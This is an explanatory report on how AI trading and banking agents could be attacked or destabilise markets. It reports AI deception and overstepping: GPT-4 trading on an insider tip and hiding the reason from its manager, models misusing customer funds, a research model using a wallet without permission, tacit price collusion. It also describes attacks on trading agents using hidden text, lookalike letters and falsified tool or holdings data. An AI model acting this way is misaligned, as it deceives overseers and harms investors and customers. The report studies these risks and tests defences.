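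The attacker could alter headlines about one stock on one day. In one method, Rizvani and colleagues replaced letters in the company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic ones. For 99% of the headlines, this stopped the program from matching the headline to the right company. In the other, they added the words "losses and layoffs" in text invisible to readers, which reversed the score of about two-thirds of the headlines.

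Attacks that altered letters reduced the final return by an average of 3.7 percentage points, and attacks that used hidden text reduced it by 3.2 points. On $1 million, that is about $37,000 and $32,000 less profit. The owner might not notice, since the program still made money.

The worst loss was 17.7 points, and both methods produced it by changing Tesla headlines on the same day. This suggests the timing of the missed trade mattered more than the method. One attack happened to increase the return by 4.6 points. Ordinary software can convert lookalike letters and remove invisible text before a model reads the headline, but it cannot detect a false claim written in ordinary text.

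The largest loss came from false information about the agent's own account. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) compared a flexible agent, which chose its own tools and next steps, with one that followed a fixed sequence of steps. The test replayed one month of prices for about 100 US stocks, with a starting balance of $5,000 and no trading costs.

| What the attacker changed | Flexible agent's monthly return | Fixed-sequence agent's monthly return |
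|---|---|---|
| Instructions, with the trading signals reversed | Fell from 7.8% to 0.9% | Fell from 0.9% to 0.6% |
| Stored records, with false trades added | Fell from 7.8% to 1.9% | Fell from 1.0% to −0.2% |
| The report of current holdings | Rose from 7.8% to 9.8% | Fell from 0.9% to −61.0% |

In the last attack, a tool kept reporting that the fixed-sequence agent still held shares it had already sold. The agent went on selling, and each sale added to a short position, a bet that loses money when the price rises. The market rose, and the account fell to about $1,929. Checking the broker's own records or setting a strict limit on short positions would have stopped this early.

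The same attack gave the flexible agent false information that it held none of a stock, so it kept buying more. This tied up more of its money in one company, but its return improved, only because the stock's price rose. A firm that judged its agents by profit alone would have missed the fault.

Fake news also cut the flexible agent's return, from 11.6% with genuine news to 5.3%. In another test, false price data made Microsoft and Apple shares appear to crash and then recover. The agent bought during the invented crash and sold everything the next day. A day later, it wrongly counted nine Apple shares as still in its portfolio. The attacker had not altered its record of trades, so this last error was the agent's own.

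An attacker needs more access to carry out these attacks on instructions, records and tools than to post a rumour. The simulations also cover only one month, so their exact returns are weak evidence of what an agent would lose in another market.

### Why options raise the stakes

An options trade can lose far more than expected even if the agent is right about the direction of the price. Robinhood announced in July 2026 that every US customer could let an agent trade options, according to Wang and Saxena. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell shares at a set price, and the option's seller must buy them if the buyer uses that right.

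Suppose an agent predicts that a $100 stock will hold its value. It sells a put with a $100 strike price and buys another with a $95 strike price as protection, receiving a net $1 per share. A standard contract covers 100 shares, so the agent collects $100. The most it can lose is (100 − 95 − 1) × 100, or $400.

Now suppose a misleading article persuades the agent that the protective put is a waste of money, so it sells only the first put for the same $1. It could then lose (100 − 1) × 100, or $9,900, if the stock became worthless. The agent's view of the stock has not changed, so a check on whether it was buying or selling for the right reason could miss the problem. The broker would need to calculate the largest possible loss on the whole position before accepting the order.

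Wang and Saxena did not attack an options agent, so this example shows a possible loss but not how often it would happen. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) addresses that question by examining the protections in options agents that brokers and developers already offer.

### Breaking the rules without an attacker

An agent may also break the law to meet a target. In a 2023 demonstration, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio for a struggling firm. The model was under pressure to improve results when it received a tip about an unannounced merger. It had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, which means trading on important information that is not public. It often bought shares on the tip anyway, then hid the real reason from its manager.

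The researchers had not trained or told GPT-4 to deceive anyone. But they had designed the scenario to create pressure and temptation, so the result shows that such behaviour was possible but doesn't measure how common it would be in ordinary trading.

In a similar test reported in *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Biancotti and colleagues asked nine later models to act as the head of a financial firm that could use customers' money to pay its own debts. The models differed widely in their willingness to do so, and their choices changed with expected profit and regulation. These models are old too, and a more recent case is the OpenAI research model that used a wallet without permission in June 2026.

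An agent can break rules even without inside information. Wang and Saxena cite research in which language-model agents that set prices charged more than they would have in a competitive market, without being told to collude. A firm could miss this behaviour if it searched only for forbidden instructions.

Repeating the insider-trading test on a new model would not settle whether the problem has gone away, because the scenario has been public since 2023 and the model might recognise it, as Gemini recognised the AP hoax. Fresh scenarios with different companies, pressures and sources of information would provide better evidence.

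A firm investigating a suspicious trade also needs to know what the agent read beforehand. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found that studies of manipulated inputs do not record which information went into each decision and where it came from. Only one system it reviewed, NextFund, logs the path from evidence to trade. Without such a log, the firm might have to rely on the agent's explanation, and GPT-4's explanation in the demonstration left out the tip.

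## Can many trading agents acting alike crash a market?

A customer's agent that sells 300 shares because of a fake headline hurts that customer but barely moves the price. If hundreds of agents sell the same shares within a few minutes, buyers may not keep up, and the price can fall well below what the shares are worth. In a simulation by Wang and Saxena, 200 agents usually caused such a crash in a thinly traded stock, and simple halts outside the model prevented it.

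There is almost no evidence from real markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that measures herding among agents in live trading, although suitable measures exist. The available evidence comes from experiments on how similarly models behave and from simulated markets whose results depend on who else is trading.

### Why separate agents can make the same trade

Herding means many traders making the same move at about the same time. Shared models and overlapping training data, which worried Barr, can cause it even if agents never communicate. Agents also read the same news and price feeds. Many retail traders will probably copy a popular prompt or a free design such as TradingAgents. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulation in which similar prompts led to correlated trades.

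People often herd because they copy each other. In a typical laboratory test, participants trade one after another. Each gets a private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier participants did. Participants herd when they ignore their hint to follow the crowd. According to the same survey, language-model agents in Federal Reserve experiments herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information.

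That result is reassuring about copying, but copying is only one cause of herding. If a false headline reaches 400 agents directly, it becomes part of each agent's own information, and even agents that ignore the crowd will sell together.

Simulated markets give mixed results too. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that agents usually traded near an asset's true value and seldom produced the booms and busts common in experiments with people. Their final portfolios were also more alike than people's. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), average prices rose above the true value, then fell back, much as they do with human traders. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced severe bubbles, while the newer Llama 3.3 70B priced the asset almost perfectly. A regulator who tested one version of a model would therefore learn little about the next.

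### Ten forecasters worth about 1.4

A simple formula shows how much variety a crowd loses when its members make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The number of independent opinions in the group is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten forecasters count as ten independent opinions if their errors are unrelated, but as only one if their errors are identical. If each forecast has an error variance of σ², the group's average has an error variance of σ²/n_eff, where n_eff is the number of independent forecasts whose average would be equally accurate. As the group grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the forecasters' errors. With a correlation of 0.5, a group of any size is therefore equivalent to at most two independent forecasters.

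Wang and Saxena cite *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), which found that ten forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The forecasters were copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, betting on answers in a simulated market. The correlation between them was 0.696, which gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.696), or 1.38. At the same correlation, a thousand copies would be equivalent to only 1.44.

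Adding agents did not improve accuracy. A market of ten agents chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone, and accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% as the group grew from 5 to 40. Using different models helped somewhat. Across four model families, the correlation averaged 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At a correlation of 0.40, ten agents would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

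Begin and colleagues blame much of the similarity on preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kinds of answer that people rate highly. In one model family, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one.

The agents described as "forecasters" answered two-choice questions about common misconceptions, which is not much like forecasting. Models that learned the same misconceptions will fail together on such a test, so the measured correlation may be too high for trading. The formula also measures how much independent information the agents have, not how much they can sell. Four hundred agents may hold fewer than two independent opinions between them and still be able to sell 400 portfolios.

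### Do better models act more alike?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions, answered by 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

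Models that give similar exam answers may not make similar trades, so Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, repeated the comparison with financial decisions. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios that varied the gap between the price and fair value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They then removed the part of each trade that the price gap explained and compared the remainders, which were more similar between pairs of more capable models.

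These leftovers had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. An unlimited number of these models would therefore be equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones by the formula above.

Ross and colleagues found no significant effect from using the same supplier, but Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by 2 to 7 percentage points on the exam questions. Kim's evidence is better on this point because Ross's seven models came from four companies, and only three of the 21 pairs shared a supplier. The 21 pairs also reuse the same seven models, which makes the link with capability less certain than Ross's statistics suggest.

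Agents that act alike can help keep prices close to fair value. Ross and colleagues simulated markets in which copies of one model traded alongside random traders. The agents could see an estimate of fair value and traded towards it, and the price stayed closer to fair value as their share of the market increased.

The researchers then gave every agent eight comments each round claiming that this estimate was 25% to 30% too high. In markets made up entirely of agents, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the error in a market of random traders. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's trades moved the price in the right direction, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for a Gemini model. With ordinary, mixed commentary, all of the three models' trades had done so.

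The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, and no trader in the market had better information, so this was a very hard test. The results don't fully prove the claim in the paper's title, because each market contained copies of a single model. The growing similarity between *different* advanced models therefore could not have caused the mispricing. The experiments support the two halves of the argument separately.

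### The 2010 flash crash as a benchmark

A flash crash is a very fast, deep fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes or hours. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell about 9%, briefly losing nearly $1 trillion in value, and recovered within the hour. A large automated selling program was running at the time. As prices became more volatile, the market also thinned, so each sale moved the price further.

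Wang and Saxena built a simulated market that can reproduce a fall of this size, then added agents. It trades one stock, worth $100, for one hour. The main rules are:

- Each agent manages 300 shares and decides every 240 seconds, the delay measured for TradingAgents. It buys or sells as often as the real models did in the tests described in the previous section.
- Each share sold lowers the price by $0.0004, so an agent that sells everything lowers it by 12 cents. In a volatile market, the effect can grow up to fivefold.
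- Value traders, who know the stock is worth $100, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below that. They sell at the same rate when the price is above it.

The results can be checked by hand using these rules. If someone sells 120,000 shares over 600 seconds, or 200 a second, the price must fall until value traders want to buy 200 a second. That happens $2.50 (200/80) below the starting price of $100. The simulated fall was 2.6%. For a sale of 220,000 shares over 300 seconds, the same calculation gives a fall of $9.17. The simulated fall was 9.2%, about the size of the 2010 crash.

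Four hundred agents also hold 120,000 shares, but they can sell them within 240 seconds. If 14 in 15 of them sell after receiving a fake headline, they sell 467 shares a second, which would lower the price by $5.83. The simulated fall was larger, at 9.6%, probably because some orders arrive in bunches and the market thins as the price moves.

### How many agents it takes

Wang and Saxena counted any fall of at least 5% below the stock's true value as a flash crash. They ran each setting 50 times with three kinds of shock:

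- **A fake headline.** With no agents, the false report of a regulatory investigation lowered the price by 0.1%. With agents following DeepSeek V4 Flash's decisions, it caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% with 200 and every run with 300. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna gave similar rates.
- **A large sale.** Without agents, the market absorbed the sale of 120,000 shares with a 2.6% fall. DeepSeek's agents turned it into a crash in 32% of runs with 200 agents and 94% with 300, because they sold once the falling price had put them at a loss.
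- **A crash that starts elsewhere.** Adding 200 DeepSeek agents deepened the 9.2% fall to 13.8%. With 400 agents it reached 17.3%, and 800 agents took it to 23.7%.

The last two results depend heavily on the model. With 400 Gemini agents, the outside crash deepened only to 10.8%, because Gemini bought some shares as the price fell. With 400 Luna agents, it did not deepen at all, because Luna never traded on price changes alone. The estimates are also less precise than they look, because Wang and Saxena had only nine answers from each model for each market condition. When they resampled those answers at random, the large sale crashed the market in 40% to 100% of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents.

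The evidence for the headline crash is stronger. In a separate check, Luna itself made each agent's decisions after the headline and was given prices that the agents had moved. Two hundred agents crashed the market in 9 of 10 runs, and 400 agents crashed it in all 5 runs.

An attacker could profit from this without hijacking any agents. They would sell borrowed shares, post the false headline and buy the shares back once the agents had pushed the price down. With 400 agents, the investors who owned them lost an average of 5.2% of their holdings, or about $1,560 on 300 shares, even though the price recovered within minutes.

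### What each control does, and what it costs

Wang and Saxena tested three protections that the published designs lack. Source corroboration stops an agent from acting on a headline until a second source confirms it. Hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading after it loses 3% of a full position. The fast path freezes agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price falls by three times its typical calm-market variation within 60 seconds.

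The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Protection | Fake headline | Large sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Source corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Fast path | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

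Checking news against a second outlet protects only against false news, and it can fail if the second outlet copies the first. When the check failed for a random half of 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs. Hard limits act a little late against a headline because the agents sell before they have lost anything, and 6% of headline runs with hard limits still ended in a crash.

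The fast path gave the most protection by itself but caused some false alarms. In an hour with no shock, it halted the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the more active Gemini agents 2.4 times. Raising the trigger from three to five times normal variation reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. Combined with the fast path, the hard limits reduced the Gemini agents' normal trading by more than half, mainly because an agent that already holds 300 shares can't buy more under a 300-share cap. A 600-share cap restored the trading with almost no loss of protection.

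To test whether a halt hurts investors by trapping them when bad news is true, Wang and Saxena lowered the stock's real value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the fast path and hard limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value. This result depends on value traders who know the new value immediately, which real traders rarely do.

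Every agent in these tests had the same controls. If only one broker installed them, it would protect its own customers from selling near the bottom, but it couldn't stop other firms' agents from causing the crash. That gives each firm less reason to accept the controls' false alarms.

### Why stop-losses made things worse

A stop-loss is a reasonable way for one small investor to limit a loss. But when Wang and Saxena gave every agent a stop-loss at 3%, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks.

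The stop-loss orders meant to protect the agents turned the outside crash into a collapse in all 150 runs. Once the price reached about $97, the first agents sold, and each sale of 300 shares lowered the price by at least 12 cents. That pushed other agents to their own 3% loss, so they sold too. The fast path didn't help because stop-loss orders bypassed it.

Wang and Saxena conclude that an agent that reaches its loss limit should stop trading and keep its shares. This is a drawback for a customer whose shares really are becoming worthless. Setting different limits for different customers would probably make a chain reaction less severe, but the experiment did not test that.

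### Why the US trading pause rarely helped

US exchanges already have a safeguard called Limit Up-Limit Down against sudden moves in a single stock. For large stocks, the simulation's version prevents trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

After the fake headline, the rule did not pause trading in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the five-minute average used to set its limit falls along with the price. Suppose the price holds at $100 for one minute, then falls steadily to $92 over four minutes. The five-minute average is now $96.80, and the limit, 5% below that, is $91.96. The stock has lost 8% of its value without reaching the limit.

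The rule did better in the faster outside crash. It paused trading about twice per run and, with 400 DeepSeek agents, reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%. The fast path reacts sooner because it uses only 60 seconds of trading data and compares the move with normal variation. An exchange would struggle to apply such a sensitive trigger to everyone because ordinary bursts of trading would keep halting the market.

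### How much depends on the assumptions

The simulated stock is thinly traded, so a $12 million sale moves its price by 2.6%. Wang and Saxena repeated the main test in deeper markets and found that the number of agents needed to cause a crash grew in proportion to the market's depth. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. They note that 1,500 is about 1% of the agentic accounts Robinhood reported in September 2026.

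The result is less alarming when measured in dollars. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of one stock, whereas the average agentic account at Robinhood held about $1,700 in total. Matching the 1,500 simulated agents would take about 27,000 average accounts with all their money in the same stock, or 18% of all the money in Robinhood's agentic accounts. The original thin market is easier to disrupt, because its 200 simulated agents hold $6 million, equivalent to 2.4% of the money in those accounts. A crash in a small, fashionable stock is therefore much more plausible than one in Microsoft.

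The timing of the agents' decisions matters just as much. In the main test, every agent takes 240 seconds to decide, so all the orders arrive within four minutes. Real customers use different designs and schedules. When Wang and Saxena varied the decision time between 60 and 600 seconds, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of headline runs, down from 100%. With 600 agents, the market still crashed in 97% of them.

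Splitting each agent's sale into four orders also helped, since 200 agents then never caused a crash, although 400 always did. Most of these changes raise the number of agents needed to cause a crash but don't remove the danger. Many real agents need a customer's approval for each trade, which is the default in Robinhood's app, and the simulation leaves out the delay this causes.

The simulation's buyers, who profit from correcting the price, are a crude model of professional traders. They never run out of money, and the simulation doesn't model fear or doubt that the stock is worth $100. Real traders would have to decide whether the headline was true before buying. But professional firms might recognise a wave of automated selling and buy much sooner than the simulated buyers do. They might also sell ahead of the agents to buy back at a lower price, which would deepen the fall.

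### Would varied models or faster arbitrage dampen shocks?

A market with many kinds of agent should be harder to push in one direction. Wang and Saxena tested this by mixing their three models equally. With 400 agents, the outside crash deepened to only 12.8%, compared with 17.3% for DeepSeek alone, because Luna's agents did not sell as the price fell. Mixing the models did almost nothing to reduce the effect of the fake headline, since all three usually sold in response to it.

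Giving the agents five different investor personalities had a larger effect on the main result. With 200 DeepSeek agents, crashes fell from about 90% of runs to 4%, because the agents playing long-term savers and value investors held their shares. But some of the new personalities followed price trends, and these led Luna's agents to sell as prices fell, which the agents had not done before. With 400 Luna agents, the large sale caused a crash in every run.

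In *Dissecting AI Trading*, some markets that mixed two models had smaller bubbles than the worse model produced alone, while others had bubbles just as large. So diversity seems to help when it adds traders who react differently to the particular shock. Counting model suppliers would be a poor way for a regulator to measure that diversity.

Arbitrage, in the broad sense of buying underpriced assets and selling overpriced ones, has a more direct effect. Doubling the number of value traders in Wang and Saxena's market reduced the outside crash with 400 agents from 17.3% to 8.6%. It also prevented 200 agents from causing a headline crash, though 400 still did. The agents in Ross and colleagues' first simulation helped in this way themselves as long as their information was accurate.

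Faster models would dampen a shock only if they acted as arbitrageurs, buying when the price fell below the stock's value. When DeepSeek's agents made decisions every 60 seconds instead of every 240, they sold sooner as the price fell and deepened the outside crash to 35.9%.

Professionals don't always provide that support in real markets either. The Bank of England's November *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) describes a sharp fall in AI-related shares after the US midterm elections, which some hedge funds amplified by selling to reduce their borrowing. Leveraged funds, which use borrowing or similar methods to magnify returns, had a similar effect in South Korea. Damage to other markets was limited in both cases. Herding is thus an existing weakness that agents could make worse, though markets have recently coped with moderate amounts of it.

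### Could trading agents collude?

Some traders earn money by offering, all day, to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. Competition keeps the gap small, perhaps 2 cents. But two trading agents might each learn that narrowing the gap only provokes the other to narrow it too, and both might settle at 10 cents without exchanging messages or any agreement between their owners. A customer who bought 300 shares and later sold them would then pay $30 for the gap instead of $6.

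Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in 2024 that trading agents could collude in ways that evade detection, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. He added that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that Hall raised the danger of collusion again in November 2026, along with threats to the supply of buyers and sellers.

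Collusion is difficult to prove because high prices can have other causes. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) ran a classic market experiment with language models as the buyers and sellers. Human traders reliably reach the competitive price in this kind of market, but the models did so only partly, and the smallest model came closest. If models trade above the competitive price even when they aren't cooperating, a high price is weak evidence of collusion. The same doubt applies to the research mentioned earlier in which price-setting agents charged above the competitive price.

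A better test would prevent the agents from seeing and responding to each other's offers. If prices then fell, collusion would be a more likely explanation than poor trading.

Agents can also learn to exploit one another. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulated trader that controlled a language model posting on a social feed. The trader learned to mislead another trader that followed the sentiment of the posts, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

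Collusion would mostly make trading more expensive, but it could also make a crash deeper. If the agents that normally offer to buy shares all lowered their offers or withdrew together, each sale would push the price down further. In Wang and Saxena's market, halving the number of value traders doubled the outside crash to 18.4% before any agents took part.

### Market-wide kill switches

In October 2025, Hall told members of parliament that the Bank of England saw no current systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He named herding as a possible future risk. By the following summer, the Bank was discussing how to stop a crash caused by agents.

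In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether markets need new guardrails, perhaps similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden raised this as a research question and did not propose a rule. In September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

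A switch that stops all trading would be easy to understand, and it would work even if nobody knew which model was at fault. But it would also block the buyers who bring prices back up. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the fast path avoided this problem by freezing only the agents' orders while value traders kept buying. An attacker might also use false news to trigger a market-wide halt.

Switches inside each firm would be more precise, but many firms may not have them. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks lacked either a kill switch for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures. EU rules already require firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

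Central banks are trying to find out which kind of intervention would work. In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced *Project Logos* (2026), a joint simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank in which language models act as portfolio managers. The project will look for the causes of correlated behaviour, compare the models with simpler rule-based traders and test ways of changing how the models behave under stress. Breeden also wants such work to explore whether developers could build public goals, such as stable markets, into an agent's objectives.

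A switch aimed only at agents would need a reliable way to recognise their orders. Robinhood could label every order from its agentic accounts, but an agent that logs in with a customer's password places orders that look like the customer's own.

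## Could agents that move deposits speed up a bank run?

Agents could speed up a bank run because they can check the news all night and move a customer's savings as soon as something looks wrong. A bank that runs out of money rarely recovers, unlike share prices, which usually recover from a flash crash within minutes.

Nobody has yet reported a bank run caused by agents. The danger depends mostly on whether agents gain control of large uninsured deposits. Several of the biggest US banks currently refuse to let outside agents move any money. Agents are more likely to start by moving savings to accounts that pay better interest, which would cut banks' profits but not necessarily drain their deposits.

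### How a healthy bank can fail

In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed that a bank that lends out most of its deposits can fail, even if its loans are sound, because depositors expect each other to withdraw. Each then does better by withdrawing before the others. The same bank can pay everyone if depositors expect each other to stay, because then only those who need cash withdraw it.

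Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million. It has $10 million in cash and loans worth $95 million, which leaves a cushion of $5 million. If it has to sell loans in a hurry, buyers pay only 85 cents on the dollar.

- **Depositors withdraw $20 million.** The bank uses its cash and sells $11.8 million of loans to raise the rest. It still has $83.2 million of loans against $80 million of deposits, so it survives.
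- **Depositors withdraw $50 million.** The bank has to sell $47.1 million of loans. The remaining $47.9 million can't cover the remaining $50 million of deposits.
- **Everyone withdraws.** The bank can raise only $90.75 million, so the last depositors in the queue get nothing.

The most that depositors can withdraw before the bank becomes insolvent is:

W = C + E × h / (1 − h)

Here C is the bank's cash, E is its cushion and h is the price it gets for each dollar of loans. The example gives 10 + 5 × 0.85/0.15, or about $38 million. A depositor who expects more than 38% of the money to be withdrawn should withdraw too.

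With more time, the bank might find buyers who pay 95 cents. The formula then gives $105 million, which is more than its total deposits, so the bank would survive even if every depositor withdrew. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) likewise explains that a bank can respond to slow withdrawals by selling assets or finding other funding, but fast withdrawals can make it fail before it does either.

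### Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served American technology start-ups, whose accounts often held far more than the $250,000 that US deposit insurance covers. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) reports that 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, and that customers withdrew over $40 billion, about 24% of the total, on 9 March 2023. Regulators closed the bank the next day.

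SVB was weaker than the bank in the example because rising interest rates had reduced the market value of its long-term bonds. PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* attributes the collapse to this interest-rate risk, a shortage of ready cash and a concentrated group of depositors. Its collapse is therefore better evidence of how fast a modern run can be than of panic destroying a sound bank.

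Rajan and Ruaño cite research on payments data that found run-like withdrawals at 22 banks that month, driven by a small number of large depositors. Other research they cite found that Twitter posts helped fuel the run on SVB. Depositors needed only phones and online banking, so agents would speed up a process that already took less than two days.

### Moving savings to a better rate

In September 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned that agents could soon move household cash automatically. According to Apollo's *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?*, the average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, while the accounts an agent might choose pay 3.3% to 5.0%. A household with $10,000 would earn $10 a year in the average checking account and $330 to $500 in the others.

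Slok's example was Muse, a personal agent from Meta. It launched on 8 September and topped the App Store rankings within ten days, according to PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?* (2026).

Banks could lose a lot of cheap funding if agents move customers' deposits. Customers of JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Bank of America keep roughly $1.6 trillion in accounts that earn nothing, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). Paying 1% on that money would cost the three banks $16 billion a year. *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money* (Mukherjee, 2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that agents put $65 billion of banks' deposit income at risk.

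Slok called this a possible bank run, a misleading term because money that leaves one bank for a better rate usually goes to another, and the first bank can try to win it back by paying more. Beliūnas (2026), in *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking’s cheapest money*, argues that most of the cash would never leave the banking system and that agents threaten banks' profits long before their deposits.

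But lower profits leave a bank with less protection in a run. Suppose the bank in the example has to pay one percentage point more on its deposits and has no other profit to cover the cost. After a year, its cushion has fallen from $5 million to $4 million, and it can survive about $33 million of withdrawals instead of $38 million.

### Why inertia protects banks now

A gap of 3 or 4 percentage points can last because most customers never move their money. This inertia gives banks cheap funding and probably also time in a crisis, since a customer who never compares interest rates is unlikely to watch for signs of trouble at the bank. Agents could remove both benefits because they can check every day with almost no effort. Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, suggests that Slok may be slightly premature.

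Banks have also restricted what outside agents can do. In one week in October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab all said that outside agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week. Barmann (2026) reports in *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* that banks were rewriting their terms of service to ban such agents. Agents can still read balances through authorised connections, so they can tell a customer about a better rate and leave the customer to make the transfer.

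These bans protect the banks' profits as well as their customers. JPMorgan is building its own tool, Smart Cash, to move clients' money automatically between checking accounts and higher-yielding brokerage products. A customer who uses it may earn more, but the money stays with JPMorgan. Smaller banks that want deposits have a reason to welcome outside agents, but their welcome doesn't help much while the customer's current bank refuses to let an agent send the money.

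### Leaving at the first sign of trouble

A shared trigger is enough to cause a sudden run on deposits. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, told Banking Dive in June 2026 that he worried about customers giving their agents standing orders to act on any rumour about their bank: "just get my money the heck out of there". He told regulators that with agents, SVB could have failed in seconds. The economist Simon Johnson similarly warned lawmakers that once agents spot a weakness, "it'll be seconds, not minutes, before the deposits run out the ...", according to Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs*.

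Even a careful agent without such an order might withdraw a deposit on weak evidence. Suppose it manages $1 million of a company's money, all of it uninsured, at the bank in the example. If everyone runs, depositors recover an average of 90.75 cents on the dollar, so the company would lose $92,500 on average. Moving the money might cost $50 in fees and lost interest, so it is worth moving if the chance of a run is above 50/92,500, or about 0.05%.

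A depositor's agent loses almost nothing by moving money on a false rumour, so it has less reason to wait for confirmation than a trading agent, which can lose money if it sells on a false headline and the price recovers. Every agent could make a sensible decision for its own customer, and their combined withdrawals could still cause the bank to fail.

Fintech Takes describes how a run might happen without any rumour. In its scenario, many uninsured depositors tell their agents to minimise the risk of loss. The agents read the same press release, separately conclude that the bank has become riskier, and all move the money. Agents that use the same model are more likely to reach the same conclusion, as is also true of trading agents.

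### The European Central Bank experiment

Anand and colleagues used a simulated investment fund to test whether AI investors would rush to cash out together. The European Central Bank (ECB) published the work in May 2026. Several AI investors each owned shares in the fund and had to decide separately whether to cash them in or keep them.

Cashing in brought a small but certain payment. Staying could pay more, but it paid nothing if the fund defaulted. The best choice depended on the strength of the economy and on what the other investors did:

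- In a very weak economy, the fund failed whatever the investors chose.
- In a strong economy, it survived even if everyone cashed in, so nobody had a good reason to leave.
- In between, staying was right if the others stayed, and leaving was right if they left, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model.

Some of the investors were Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error. In its simplest form, such an algorithm keeps a score for each action and updates it after each result:

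new score = old score + α × (payoff − old score)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each result changes the score. Suppose α is 0.5, staying has a score of 1.5 and cashing in has a score of 1. A single default, with a payoff of 0, lowers the score for staying to 0.75. Cashing in now has the higher score, so the algorithm seldom stays long enough to learn that defaults are rare. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either.

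The Q-learning investors all withdrew their money, even when the economy was strong and the fund was safe. They coordinated on an outcome that left them all worse off.

Language models did better, and none cashed in when the economy was strong. When the economy was in the middle range, however, identical models with the same instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so some stayed and others left. Anand and colleagues had a language model classify the investors' written reasoning and found that, as the economy improved, more investors expected the others to stay.

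That unpredictability could determine whether a real bank fails. The bank in the example would survive if 30% of the money left but fail if 45% did, and a supervisor couldn't tell in advance which to expect.

When each language model received its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy, the models' beliefs became more alike and they took the same action. The Q-learning algorithms did not respond to this information. Anand and colleagues see giving the models such information as a possible remedy for their unpredictability, but agents that act alike can also all withdraw at once.

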